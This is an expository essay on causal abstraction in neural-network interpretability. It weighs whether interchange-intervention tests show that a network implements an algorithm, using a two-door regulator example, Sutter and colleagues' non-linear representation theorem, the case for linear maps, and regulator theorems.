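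If the memory implements the belief, the swap should change the belief in "left" from 0.059 to 0.941. The regulator should then open the left door instead of the right when the goal is the prize door, and the right door instead of the left when the goal is the empty door. The base readings still favour the right door, so opening the left door will find the prize with a probability of only 0.059. The high-level model predicts this poor result, so it counts towards a pass. If the source run's readings had disagreed, the regulator should take the sure 0.7 under either goal.

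The test also distinguishes the tally, which the regulator uses, from the log of raw readings, which it doesn't. Swapping the tally gives the predicted action for every base, source and goal, so its IIA is 100%. Swapping the log doesn't change the action, so the action matches the prediction only when the base and the source lead to the same belief. If we draw both runs at their natural frequencies, that happens in 0.34² + 0.32² + 0.34² = 33% of cases.

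A swap made after the goal has arrived can distinguish a belief from a decision. For example, the base could be "right, right" with the empty door as the goal, and the source "left, left" with the prize door as the goal. The regulator opens the left door in both runs. If the copied part holds only the belief, the regulator should combine the source's belief in "left" with the base's goal of opening the empty door, and open the right door. If the part holds the chosen action, or has no effect on the choice, the regulator will still open the left door.

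Finally, suppose that the regulator mixes the tally t with the goal g, which is +1 for the prize door and −1 for the empty one, in two units with the values u = t + g and v = t − g. Neither unit alone implements the belief. In the base run, u is −3 and v is −1. In the source run, u is 3 and v is 1. Copying both units transfers the source's goal as well as its belief, and the regulator opens the left door. Copying u alone gives a tally of 1 and a goal of 2, a combination that no run produces. An alignment map solves the problem by recoding the units as (u + v)/2, which is the tally, and (u − v)/2, which is the goal. Up to a change of scale, DAS looks for this kind of coordinate. Copying only the recoded tally sets u to 1 and v to 3, and the regulator opens the right door, as the belief model predicts.

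## The view that passing the test is all that implementation means

With an alignment map that separates the tally from the goal, the two-door regulator does what the belief model predicts after every swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system that passes in this way, for every input and every combination of variables, implements the high-level model, and that there is no further fact about implementation. They first propose abstraction under some alignment map only as a necessary condition for implementation, but later in the paper they are inclined to treat it as sufficient too, whichever invertible map is needed.

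### Explanation and control

Their argument relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if something else had been different, and so identifying what someone could change to control it. A thermostat's setting explains a room's temperature because changing the setting would change the temperature, whereas a thermometer's reading does not, since warming the thermometer in your hand wouldn't change the room's temperature. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use causal explanation as their model for explaining why a network makes its predictions.

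On this view, a computational explanation is a causal explanation stated in an algorithm's terms. If a mapping lets us set each of the algorithm's variables without changing the others, and the system always responds as the algorithm predicts, we can answer every what-if question that can be posed with those variables. For the regulator, we know what it would do if it were confident that the prize was behind the left door but wanted the empty one, or if it had no idea where the prize was. Because the mapping gives the right answer to every what-if question about belief, there are no grounds left for denying that the regulator implements the belief.

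*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that distributed alignment search tests a hypothesis only under a specified family of interventions, usually swaps between pairs of inputs. A perfect score on those swaps does not show how the system would respond to inputs outside the test or after further training.

Under a complicated alignment map, setting a high-level variable may require an operation on the system that nobody can work out or carry out. Woodward's account requires only that the manipulation be possible in principle. Geiger, Harding and Icard grant that people who want practical ways to control the system may hesitate to call such a mapping a good explanation.

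### How this sharpens Chalmers's account

The idea that implementation is a matter of causal structure is older than causal abstraction. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, but dating from 1993), Chalmers proposed that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that such a match is worthless because even a rock has one. We can sort the states a rock passes through in seven minutes into two classes, A and B, so that the rock alternates between them as a simple two-state machine would.

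Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the rock matches only a single run. An implementation must also make the right transitions from states it never happens to enter, regardless of how it might have reached them. But this requirement was still too weak. One machine might output zero for every number it receives, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers showed that the first machine would count as implementing the prime tester if it merely kept a record of its inputs and had a dial that stayed wherever someone set it. The record is different for every sequence of inputs, so a mapping can assign to each record the state the prime tester would have reached.

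Chalmers therefore divided the computation's state into components, required each component to have its own physical region, and required the system to make the right transition from every combination of component values. A computation with 1,000 components of ten values each imposes at least 10^1000 constraints, which almost no system would satisfy by accident.

Causal abstraction gives precise definitions for the loose parts of this account. Interventions replace the phrase "however it came to be in them", and the equation between the two routes replaces the mirroring. Separate groups of low-level variables replace Chalmers's components. The regions are harder to carry over. Chalmers suspected that requiring them was too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may store the same quantity in different places at different times. He suggested a two-stage definition, in which the system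 implements some complicated automaton region by region, and that automaton is related purely mathematically to the simpler one. Recoding a system and then grouping its variables has much the same form.

Chalmers left open how far one could relax the requirement, but warned against relaxing it completely. If each component can be an arbitrary function of the system's whole state, a system with no interacting parts can count as having them. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow any invertible function of the whole state and rely on the interventions to keep the variables independent.

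### The circuit that never uses its intermediate result

The hardest case for this position is a circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard call M*. In it, D1 records whether the first pair matches but doesn't affect the answer, which D2 computes alone. The recoding keeps D1 as B1 and computes B2 by comparing D1 with D2.

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | Recoded B1 | Recoded B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
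| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a different pair of values for D1 and D2, and a different pair for B1 and B2, so the recoding loses no information. It works only because D1 exists, since the circuit could not recover two binary variables from D2, a single binary variable.

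"Setting B1" in M* means changing D1 and D2 together, so that B2 still reports on the second pair:

- To set B1 to "same", fix D1 at 1 and make D2 report whether the second pair matches.
- To set B1 to "different", fix D1 at 0 and make D2 report whether the second pair differs.
- To set B2 to "same", leave D1 alone and make D2 report whether the first pair matches.
- To set B2 to "different", leave D1 alone and make D2 report whether the first pair differs.

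These recipes need adjusting when we combine them. Suppose we set B2 to "same" and then apply the recipe for setting B1 to "same" unchanged. D2 would go back to checking the second pair, undoing the first change. The correct second step is to fix D2 at 1. What counts as setting B1 therefore depends on what we have already set. Once the recipes allow for this, we can apply them in either order with the same result, as with ordinary interventions on two separate variables.

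M* also passes every interchange test. Take the base (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and the source (0, 1, 1, 0), where both differ. D2 is 1 in both runs, because the answer to each is "same". Recoded, the base has B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, and the source has B1 = 0 and B2 = 0. Copying B1 from the source into the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, which decodes to D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. The circuit then outputs "different", as the three-gate circuit predicts. This state also occurs without intervention, on the input (0, 1, 1, 1).

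But D2 was 1 in both runs and is 0 after the swap, so the new value came from neither run. The alignment map computed it by comparing B1 with B2, as gate C does in the three-gate circuit. M* then only copied the result to its output. In the small ReLU network, by contrast, the experimenter copies two units and the network's own later layers combine the two relations. This difference is the best reason for denying that M* runs the algorithm.

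The defenders can answer the objection that D1 has no effect on the output. If we flip D1 from 1 to 0 while D2 stays at 1, the recoded B1 and B2 both change from 1 to 0. These changes cancel, so the three-gate circuit also predicts no change in the output. Flipping D1 is therefore not the same operation as setting B1. Chalmers considered a similar objection to the idle machine, whose record of inputs has no influence on what it does, and was unsure that requiring causal relevance would help. In a genuine prime tester that always outputs zero, the calculation has no influence on the output either.

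Chalmers's regions would exclude M*, at least if D1 and D2 are the physical parts, because B1 depends on D1 and B2 depends on both. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply in effect that D1 and D2 are no more the real variables than B1 and B2, because a system's variables depend on which operations we treat as basic. The recoding also works in reverse, so someone who began with B1 and B2 could regard D1 and D2 as the contrived pair. They take a similar view of a theorem that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task, regarding it as a recipe for control.

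Suppose a regulator built on the same plan looks up its action in a printed table of readings and goals, holds the action in a register until it is time to act, and records its posterior in a log that it never reads. Copying the log alone into another run has no effect. But we can recode the log and the register as the logged belief and a discrepancy, which is the number of places in the cycle "left, right, decline" by which the register differs from the best action for that belief and goal. In ordinary runs the discrepancy is always zero. If we swap the belief and keep the discrepancy at zero, decoding writes the best action for the new belief into the register, because the alignment map contains the whole table of best actions. The regulator therefore passes the test every time. On the view of Geiger, Harding and Icard, it implements the belief just as the regulator that acts on its tally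 does.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a system

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that many people will refuse to say that M* runs the three-gate algorithm. They think this reluctance is about explanation rather than implementation. We see only a small sample of what an agent does, and most tasks are open-ended, so a good explanation should help us predict behaviour in new cases, whereas a claim of implementation can be true without doing so.

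They give the example of a child who can say whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two faces. Suppose the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can already tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success with shapes and arrows too, because the arrow comparison can feed into the same final step. If the child fails, we would conclude that the intermediate state stood at best for sameness within a limited range of things. M* has no separate final step that could use a new comparison, so knowing that it implements the algorithm gives us no reason to expect such transfer.

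The two regulators differ in the same way if the sensors' labels are reversed, so that a reading of "left" now indicates the right door. In the regulator that acts on its tally, correcting how the tally counts corrects the action under both goals. In the regulator with the printed table, correcting the log does not change the action, so someone has to rewrite the four rows in which the readings agree. Both regulators passed the test before the change, but the result indicated the right repair only for the first.

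Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the mapping needs tighter limits if it is to support prediction. The variables it picks out should be native to the way the system works, so that new inputs put them into the right states. They suggest that this may justify the preference for linear maps in research on neural networks, and expect that brains may need different limits. They also think that predictions about further training require knowledge of how the system learns. They leave these requirements out of the definition of implementation, which would otherwise depend on how a system learns.

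The evidence that located variables help with prediction is encouraging but mixed. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict when a language model would answer correctly on altered versions of five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In one task, the model judged whether a price fell between two bounds, and the altered version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. They first used distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find where the model represented the variables of a known algorithm. They then took the values of those variables from the model's run on a new input and copied them into its runs on familiar inputs that it had answered correctly. If these runs reliably switched to the model's answer on the new input, they predicted that the answer was right.

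Each method's score was its AUC-ROC, which measures how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Copying variables raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. All the maps were linear, so the result supports using linear maps for prediction. It does not show that restricting the maps to linear ones caused the improvement, because the linear maps were not compared with a less restricted class.

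*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) adapted these methods to computer code and found a less consistent benefit. The researchers asked two language models whether programs were correct, and located a subspace that controlled the yes-or-no verdict. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on this subspace best predicted whether the verdict could be trusted when the programming language changed, beating the best method that ignored causal role by 0.04 on the same scale. The advantage did not carry over consistently to the other model, gpt-oss-20b, or to a different set of programming problems. Campos and colleagues leave open whether directions that play a causal role generalise better than others. A variable can therefore pass the test on familiar inputs and still help little on new ones, which is consistent with the distinction between implementing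 and explaining.

### Whether the dispute has only moved

Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, had already focused on explanation instead of implementation, arguing that computational explanations succeed by giving clear models of the causal structures that cognitive scientists look for, and that we can understand this success without a theory of what it is for a brain to be a computer. If that is right, whether the word "implements" applies to M* matters less than what someone could learn from applying it.

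The separation is more than verbal because the two questions are answered differently. We can calculate whether a suitable map exists for a small circuit, but we need experiments to find out whether the located variables predict anything new. People who disagree about M* may agree on both answers. When the intuition against M* is an expectation about new cases, the distinction explains that intuition and gives us a way to test it.

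It helps less with an objection to the circuit as it stands. M* has sixteen possible inputs and does not learn, so we can list everything it will ever do. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more one could demand when the behaviour to be explained is so narrow. An engineer might still want to know whether any part of M* takes in the two relations and compares them, and no part does. Geiger, Harding and Icard can reply that this is a what-if question about D1 and D2, which we can answer by choosing different variables. But then the disagreement over M* is about whether a system's physical parts limit which variables it can have, and a definition that allows every invertible map already assumes that they do not.

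The separation also makes claims of implementation less informative to researchers. Someone who says that a network implements a variable for the state of the world usually means to imply something about how the network will behave next. If any invertible map is allowed, the claim implies this only if the variables must also be "native" to the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer linear maps as one plausible way to meet that requirement in neural networks, but they give no general criterion.

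## The view that the test is empty unless the maps are restricted

Geiger, Harding and Icard allow any invertible map that produces a match, and their circuit M* illustrates how much of an algorithm such a map can supply. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible map is allowed, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. Passing the test would then show only that the network gives the right answers, which an ordinary test of its behaviour shows with less work. They conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous unless researchers assume something about how networks encode information. Most researchers assume, often without saying so, that this encoding is linear.

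### The five assumptions

The theorem concerns the kind of test that researchers run in practice, where every swapped value comes from a real run or from a run that already includes such a swap. The alignment map recodes each layer separately, and each variable of the algorithm gets its own recoded coordinates. The inputs and outputs keep their ordinary meaning. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images are countable, but vectors of arbitrary real numbers are not.
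2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always lead to different internal states.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some state of the layer makes the network prefer it strictly to all the others.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. There is a separate unit for each variable, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
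5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the most restrictive. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind current language models, satisfy it with probability 1 when their weights are random real numbers. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two that led to the same state. But a network can easily violate the assumption, since ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. In the hand-built network that compares two pairs, for example, the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) both leave h1 and h2 at zero, so no map of the first hidden layer, however complicated, could recover the first input from it.

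The smallest memory for the two-door regulator also violates the assumption, because it merges "left, right" with "right, left". It therefore can't be interpreted as a memory for the first reading. So the theorem applies to systems that store more than their task requires, as most trained networks do.

### How to build a map that always passes

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Only countably many states can occur at a given layer, because there are countably many inputs and earlier swaps. The real numbers are uncountable, so a single coordinate can represent each of these states by a different number. The alignment map recodes every coordinate this way, so each one alone identifies the state of the whole layer. Since no layer loses information, that number also identifies the input and any earlier swaps, and a table can convert it into the value that the algorithm's variable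 should have.

Suppose an experimenter swaps one coordinate. The recoded state then has the source's serial number in that coordinate and the base's in the others. If no ordinary run produces this combination, the map's inverse can decode it into any state not already in use. The proof uses a state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, and Assumption 3 guarantees that at least one exists. Because the network is continuous, all the states close enough to that one give the same answer. There are therefore uncountably many such states, so each combination can have its own, which keeps the map invertible. The next layer again preserves all the information, and the construction repeats.

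Suppose a network that plays the two-door game has a layer of two real-valued units after the goal has arrived. Four pairs of readings and two goals give eight inputs, and the layer has a different state for each. We number these states from 1 to 8 and recode state k as (k, k), assigning the first coordinate to the belief and leaving the second as a spare. Input 1 is "left, left" with the prize door as the goal, and input 8 is "right, right" with the empty door as the goal. Copying the belief from 1 into 8 gives (1, 8). The belief model combines a belief in "left" of 0.941 with the goal of opening the empty door, so it predicts the right door. We therefore decode (1, 8) into an unused state from which the network opens the right door.

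Of the 64 combinations, eight occur in ordinary runs, and we fill in the other 56 in the same way. The network then passes every swap, regardless of what its units were doing before we recoded them. We could fill in the 56 entries just as well for an algorithm that stores the first reading and looks up the second when it needs it.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The map has a separate entry for each combination of base and source. To write an entry, we must already know both the answer the algorithm predicts and how the network responds to the state we choose. No entry helps us fill in another, so the map is useless for an input we did not include.

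The construction also defeats the purpose of giving each variable its own coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exact agreement between two models under interventions does not establish where the detailed model represents each high-level variable, and that separate groups of low-level variables are meant to show this. Here the groups are separate, but each contains all the information about the input, so calling the first coordinate "belief" and the second "spare" is arbitrary.

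Interchange intervention accuracy cannot expose the trick because it depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after a swap, not on how the algorithm reaches that answer. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point this out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* and use it to train subspaces without any algorithm. The researcher supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer each swap should produce, and the rest comes from the network's own responses. On a standard benchmark, their method did about as well as one that starts from a complete algorithm, given the same amount of data and training.

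### Non-linear maps on the same-or-different task

An existence proof does not show that anyone could find such a map by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had used distributed alignment search (DAS) on a network that compares two pairs of objects. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units, and each object was a vector of four random numbers. The network answered more than 99% of new cases correctly.

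They tested three algorithms. One computes the relation within each pair and then compares the two relations. Another stores only the left pair's relation and does the rest in a single step. The last copies the first object into an internal variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. For each algorithm they tried three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map leaves the units as they are, and a search assigns units to variables.
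- The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which amounts to the rotation in DAS.
- The non-linear map is a reversible residual network with ten layers. Each layer splits the state into two halves, adds a learned function of one half to the other and then does the same in the opposite direction. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order recovers the original state, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are.

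The researchers trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and scored it on 10,000 others. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, they found the pattern that Geiger, Wu and colleagues had reported, in which IIA for the two algorithms that use relations was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

If we had only the linear results, we would conclude that the network had merged the two relations by the third layer. But a non-linear map would produce the same score whether the third layer still holds the relations separately, in a form that a rotation cannot isolate, or the map computes them afresh from whatever the layer retains about the objects.

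Results from untrained networks show that the map can account for much of a high score. A network with random weights has not learned to compare anything, yet the most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80% in its first layer. Simpler maps gradually caught up as training went on.

Sutter and colleagues ran an even more telling experiment on networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks the middle pair together with each outer pair and returns "true" if either check succeeds. The other first checks whether either outer pair matches, then checks the middle pair. They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables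 there.

| Algorithm built into the network | IIA for that algorithm, identity or linear map | IIA for the rival, identity or linear map | Both algorithms, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" checks, then "or" | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| "Or" over the outer pairs, then "and" | about 100% | about 65% | both about 100% |

The restricted maps identified the algorithm that the researchers had built in, but the non-linear map could not. This supports the view that complex maps make the test uninformative more strongly than the results on ordinary trained networks do, because nobody knows which algorithm those networks implement.

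### The algorithm that would not fit

However, IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near chance level (50%) with all three kinds of map. According to the theorem's construction, some map should give 100%.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million swaps, and its IIA did not exceed 55% even on those same swaps. When they trained it on only 1,000, its IIA on those swaps exceeded 99%, so the map could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one. The network still retained information about the first object, since every input they tried led to a distinct state. But the states for inputs with the same two relations were very close together. Among the inputs themselves, the closest pair with the same relations was 0.085 apart and the closest pair with different relations was 0.16 apart. By the third layer, these distances were 0.00033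 and 0.015. To find the first object, a map would have to magnify differences about 45 times smaller than those that separate the relations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this difficulty in reply to the theorem, observing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. That is true of the copying algorithm, but the same kind of map learned to match both algorithms that use relations. The failure does show that a map of limited power, scored on swaps outside its training data, can still reject a hypothesis. In practice the test weakens gradually as the maps become more powerful, and it becomes empty only at the extreme the theorem describes.

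The theorem does not strictly cover this task, because it requires countably many inputs and the objects are vectors of real numbers, which are uncountable. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which makes both the inputs and the internal states countable, but the proof requires uncountably many internal states.

### Pythia models and the missing name

The second set of experiments used language models from the Pythia suite, which researchers can download at many stages of training. The task is indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something away and stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Juana". The algorithm under test has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. If we copy this variable's value from a text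 in which the first person gives, the answer for Juana and Kristi should change to "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They swapped half of the recoded coordinates in the middle layer and trained each map on two passes through a million swaps. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map could align the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect when the models were untrained. For the two smallest models, the match was worse after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' internal states become bunched together late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

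They also tested the largest model throughout its training. It began to get the task right at around step 3,000. An alignment map with eight layers gave a near-perfect IIA at every stage, including the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

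The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task. They also cannot satisfy the definition of an abstraction. When the base and the source are the same text, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. Randomly drawn texts are seldom identical, so this failure hardly affects the score, and IIA can approach 100% for a system that cannot implement the algorithm under any map. A simple precaution is to report the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do. If the IIA is much higher than the accuracy, the map has learned to do part of the task.

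In these experiments, the training and test texts were different but used the same names. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test on the largest model, using one set of names to train the map and another to score it. On the untrained model, they could no longer find an alignment, even with a complex map. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map was reasonably good. The earlier perfect match on the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names, whereas the trained model contained something that worked for names in general.

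### The case for linear maps

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network encodes information in linear subspaces of its internal states, such as lines and planes. If it is true, a weighted sum of the units is enough to read off a quantity. The hypothesis is looser than the older idea that single units carry meaning, but stricter than the claim that the encoding may take any form. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace it to the connectionist research of the 1980s, and list work on language models that relies on it for subjects including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar.

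The main argument for requiring a linear map is based on what the rest of the network can use. A unit in the next layer typically begins by taking a weighted sum of the units before it, which is enough to pick out a belief that lies along a line. If recovering the belief takes ten layers of non-linear processing, the next layer cannot do it in one step, and an alignment map that does may find something the network itself never extracts. Neuroscientists often use linear maps for a similar reason, because they treat information that a linear decoder can recover as information that another part of the brain could easily read.

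The Pythia results give some support to this restriction, since linear IIA was the score that tracked the model's skill. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so linear maps too can learn some of the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen a related effect in untrained networks with very wide layers.

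*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further by defining a representation with linear maps that may not lengthen any vector. Such a map cannot magnify tiny differences, like those that distinguish the first object in the third layer of the same-or-different network. Rotations always satisfy this limit, but some invertible linear maps do not.

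Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because they think non-linear ones "weaken what a successful abstraction certifies", and they cite the theorem in support. Their other reason is practical. A linear swap is a projection, so they can measure how far an intervention moves the internal state and compare this with the distances that ordinary swaps produce.

### Codes that a rotation cannot isolate

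Requiring linear maps is a problem because some networks use other codes. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the sequence "a, b, a" would be stored as 1.01 along the direction for "a" and 0.1 along the direction for "b". To change only the first symbol, we have to remove the 1 along the direction for "a" and leave the 0.01. No fixed subspace contains only the first symbol. Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onions" because one has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next. A researcher who allowed only rotations would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for the first symbol.

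It is less clear whether large language models use such codes. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they do, including a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard count this as a linear code with more than one dimension, because a circle lies in a plane and DAS can swap a plane if the researcher assigns two coordinates to the variable. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. But researchers have assumed linear maps in nearly all their searches, so the lack of examples is limited evidence that none exist.

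This is the dilemma in the title of the paper by Sutter and colleagues. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network really uses. If we allow more complex maps, IIA rises with their complexity, and there is no principled place to stop. A two-layer map fits more than a one-layer map, and an eight-layer map fits an untrained model. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where we have reason to believe that the features are linear and otherwise examining the trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy.

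### An older dispute about probes

Researchers had the same difficulty with probes. A linear probe may miss information that is present, while a more powerful one may learn to compute the quantity itself. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything that the input determines. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues also relies on the premise that layers preserve the input, which they take from earlier work on probes by co-author Tiago Pimentel.

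Researchers proposed ways to penalise probes for their power. Some measured how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and lowered its score accordingly. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured how briefly the data could be described using the probe. Sutter and colleagues judged that none of these methods settled the matter.

Causal abstraction was supposed to improve on probing, because an intervention tests whether the network uses the information. This still holds when the alignment map only rotates the state, since the swapped part comes from a real run and the network has to process the result. But a powerful alignment map is in one respect more dangerous than a powerful probe, because it writes the altered state back into the network. A probe only reads the state, so it can at worst exaggerate what is there. In the 56-entry table for the two-door network,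 the inverse map returns a state that was selected because it leads to the desired action, and the network's response then counts as evidence for the hypothesis.

We can apply the discount for memorisation to alignment maps by using an untrained network as the control. This works well when the map is simple, but with the eight-layer map on the Pythia models, the control scores nearly 100%, so a trained network can barely score higher.

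### Whether new inputs can decide

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a recipe for control. They compare it with the good regulator theorem and its successors, which also go from successful behaviour to a conclusion about internal structure and leave the mapping unrestricted. But Wentworth's version, with its four conditions, ties the regulator's memory specifically to the posterior, whereas the theorem of Sutter and colleagues ties a network to every algorithm for its task and so cannot narrow down what the network is like inside.

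The two sides largely agree that a match would be informative if the map could be learned from a limited sample and worked on inputs outside it. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues suggest that such generalisation may separate a real understanding of a network from memorised patterns. Geiger, Harding and Icard make it their main requirement for a good explanation, though not for implementation.

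In the two-door game, suppose that the second sensor fails and the regulator receives only one reading, "left". Its belief in "left" should be 0.8. The table of 56 entries has no row for this case, so it gives no prediction. If we had instead found the tally, we would expect it to be +1. We could copy it into a run where both readings were "right" and the goal was the empty door. The regulator should then open the right door, since its belief in "left" would now be 0.8. Success would be hard to explain unless the map had found something that the regulator uses.

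Huang and colleagues have made the most developed attempt to test located variables in this way. One of their tasks was indirect object identification. They located the variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on familiar texts, then replaced the names with names from another language, and the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. They could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly by copying the variable from each new text into familiar ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.997. The best method that relied on the model's confidence reached 0.767. Copying variables was the best method in eight of the ten altered versions of their tasks.

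Huang and colleagues also found that a higher IIA generally went with better prediction, but the relation broke down as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a very high IIA but poorly predicted whether the model would be right on altered inputs. They think the model computes the quantities at these locations easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They propose that when two locations have a similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's behaviour. Researchers could apply the proposal to maps as well, by asking whether a map's extra complexity improves prediction on new inputs instead of how complex a map may be. Huang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

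Such a rule would not always favour the simpler map. On the trained Pythia model with unfamiliar names, the non-linear map did better than the linear one. The rule would also allow some maps that do part of the computing. The map for M* compares D1 with D2 rather than listing cases, so it works on all sixteen inputs even if we devised it with only a few in mind. A learned map might likewise contain a general procedure for solving the task.

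The result also depends on what counts as a new input. The maps that reached more than 80% on untrained same-or-different networks were tested on vectors that were not in their training data but came from the same distribution. Changing the names in the Pythia experiment was a harder test, and it showed that the match on the untrained model did not extend to new names.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses image networks to illustrate the danger. The networks were trained on images of digits whose ink colour always agreed with their size, and they made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the experimenters changed only the digit or only its colour, the networks' answers differed half the time from those of a model based on the digits' shapes. The networks had learned to use the colour, and no number of additional images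 in which colour and size agreed could have revealed this.

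## The view that the variable must also correspond to the world

New inputs can help us choose between alignment maps, but with any map, an interchange test compares only internal states and outputs. Calling an internal state a world model implies that it also corresponds to something outside the system, which in the two-door game is the prize's position. The high-level model contains only the readings, the belief, the goal and the action, so the test doesn't check the belief against where the prize actually is.

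Suppose wear has reduced each sensor's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6, and nobody has adjusted the regulator. When both readings indicate the left door, the prize is there with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692, so the regulator would do better to take the sure 0.7. It still opens the left door. Four pairs of base readings, two goals and four pairs of source readings give 32 possible swaps of its memory, and in every one the regulator acts as a model with a belief of 0.941 predicts. The test correctly identifies how the regulator uses its readings, but to find out that it relies on them too heavily, someone has to open the doors and count how often the readings are right.

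### Thobani's objection to the regulator theorems

The regulator theorems do define a model by its relation to the world, but Thobani (2024) argued in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition is far too permissive. Conant and Ashby required only that the regulator's action be a function of the system's state. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt rolls into the hole. The simplest way to succeed is to hold the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant is a function of the hole's location, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the angle counts as a model of that location.

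The internal model principle, a family of results in control theory that began in the 1970s, sets a higher standard. A controller has to keep a system in a good state despite disturbances from its environment. Under certain assumptions, once control is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its current one, and different states of the environment correspond to different states of the controller. The controller therefore steps through a copy of the environment's sequence of states.

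Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumps that shrink until the ground is level. Each ground height compresses the spring to a different length, so the lengths follow the same sequence as the heights, and the spring meets both criteria. But nothing uses the spring's length to predict the ground. The spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so it couldn't be removed and run on its own to predict what lies ahead.

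We could require the controller to be cut off from the environment once control is perfect. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, and it contains a clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation. We can work out whether the current wave is high or low from the rock's position, which shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its clock, which shows the time. If we group the combinations of position and clock reading that occur with high waves into one state and the rest into another, the rock's states match the waves exactly, although no wave has affected it since the first.

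To predict the waves from the rock, a person would need to recognise the grouped states without looking at the sea. Thobani argues that this would generally take an infinite list, because the clock never repeats a state. But if the clock counted its ticks, the person could predict the waves by checking whether the count was odd or even, though the rock itself would still not use the match.

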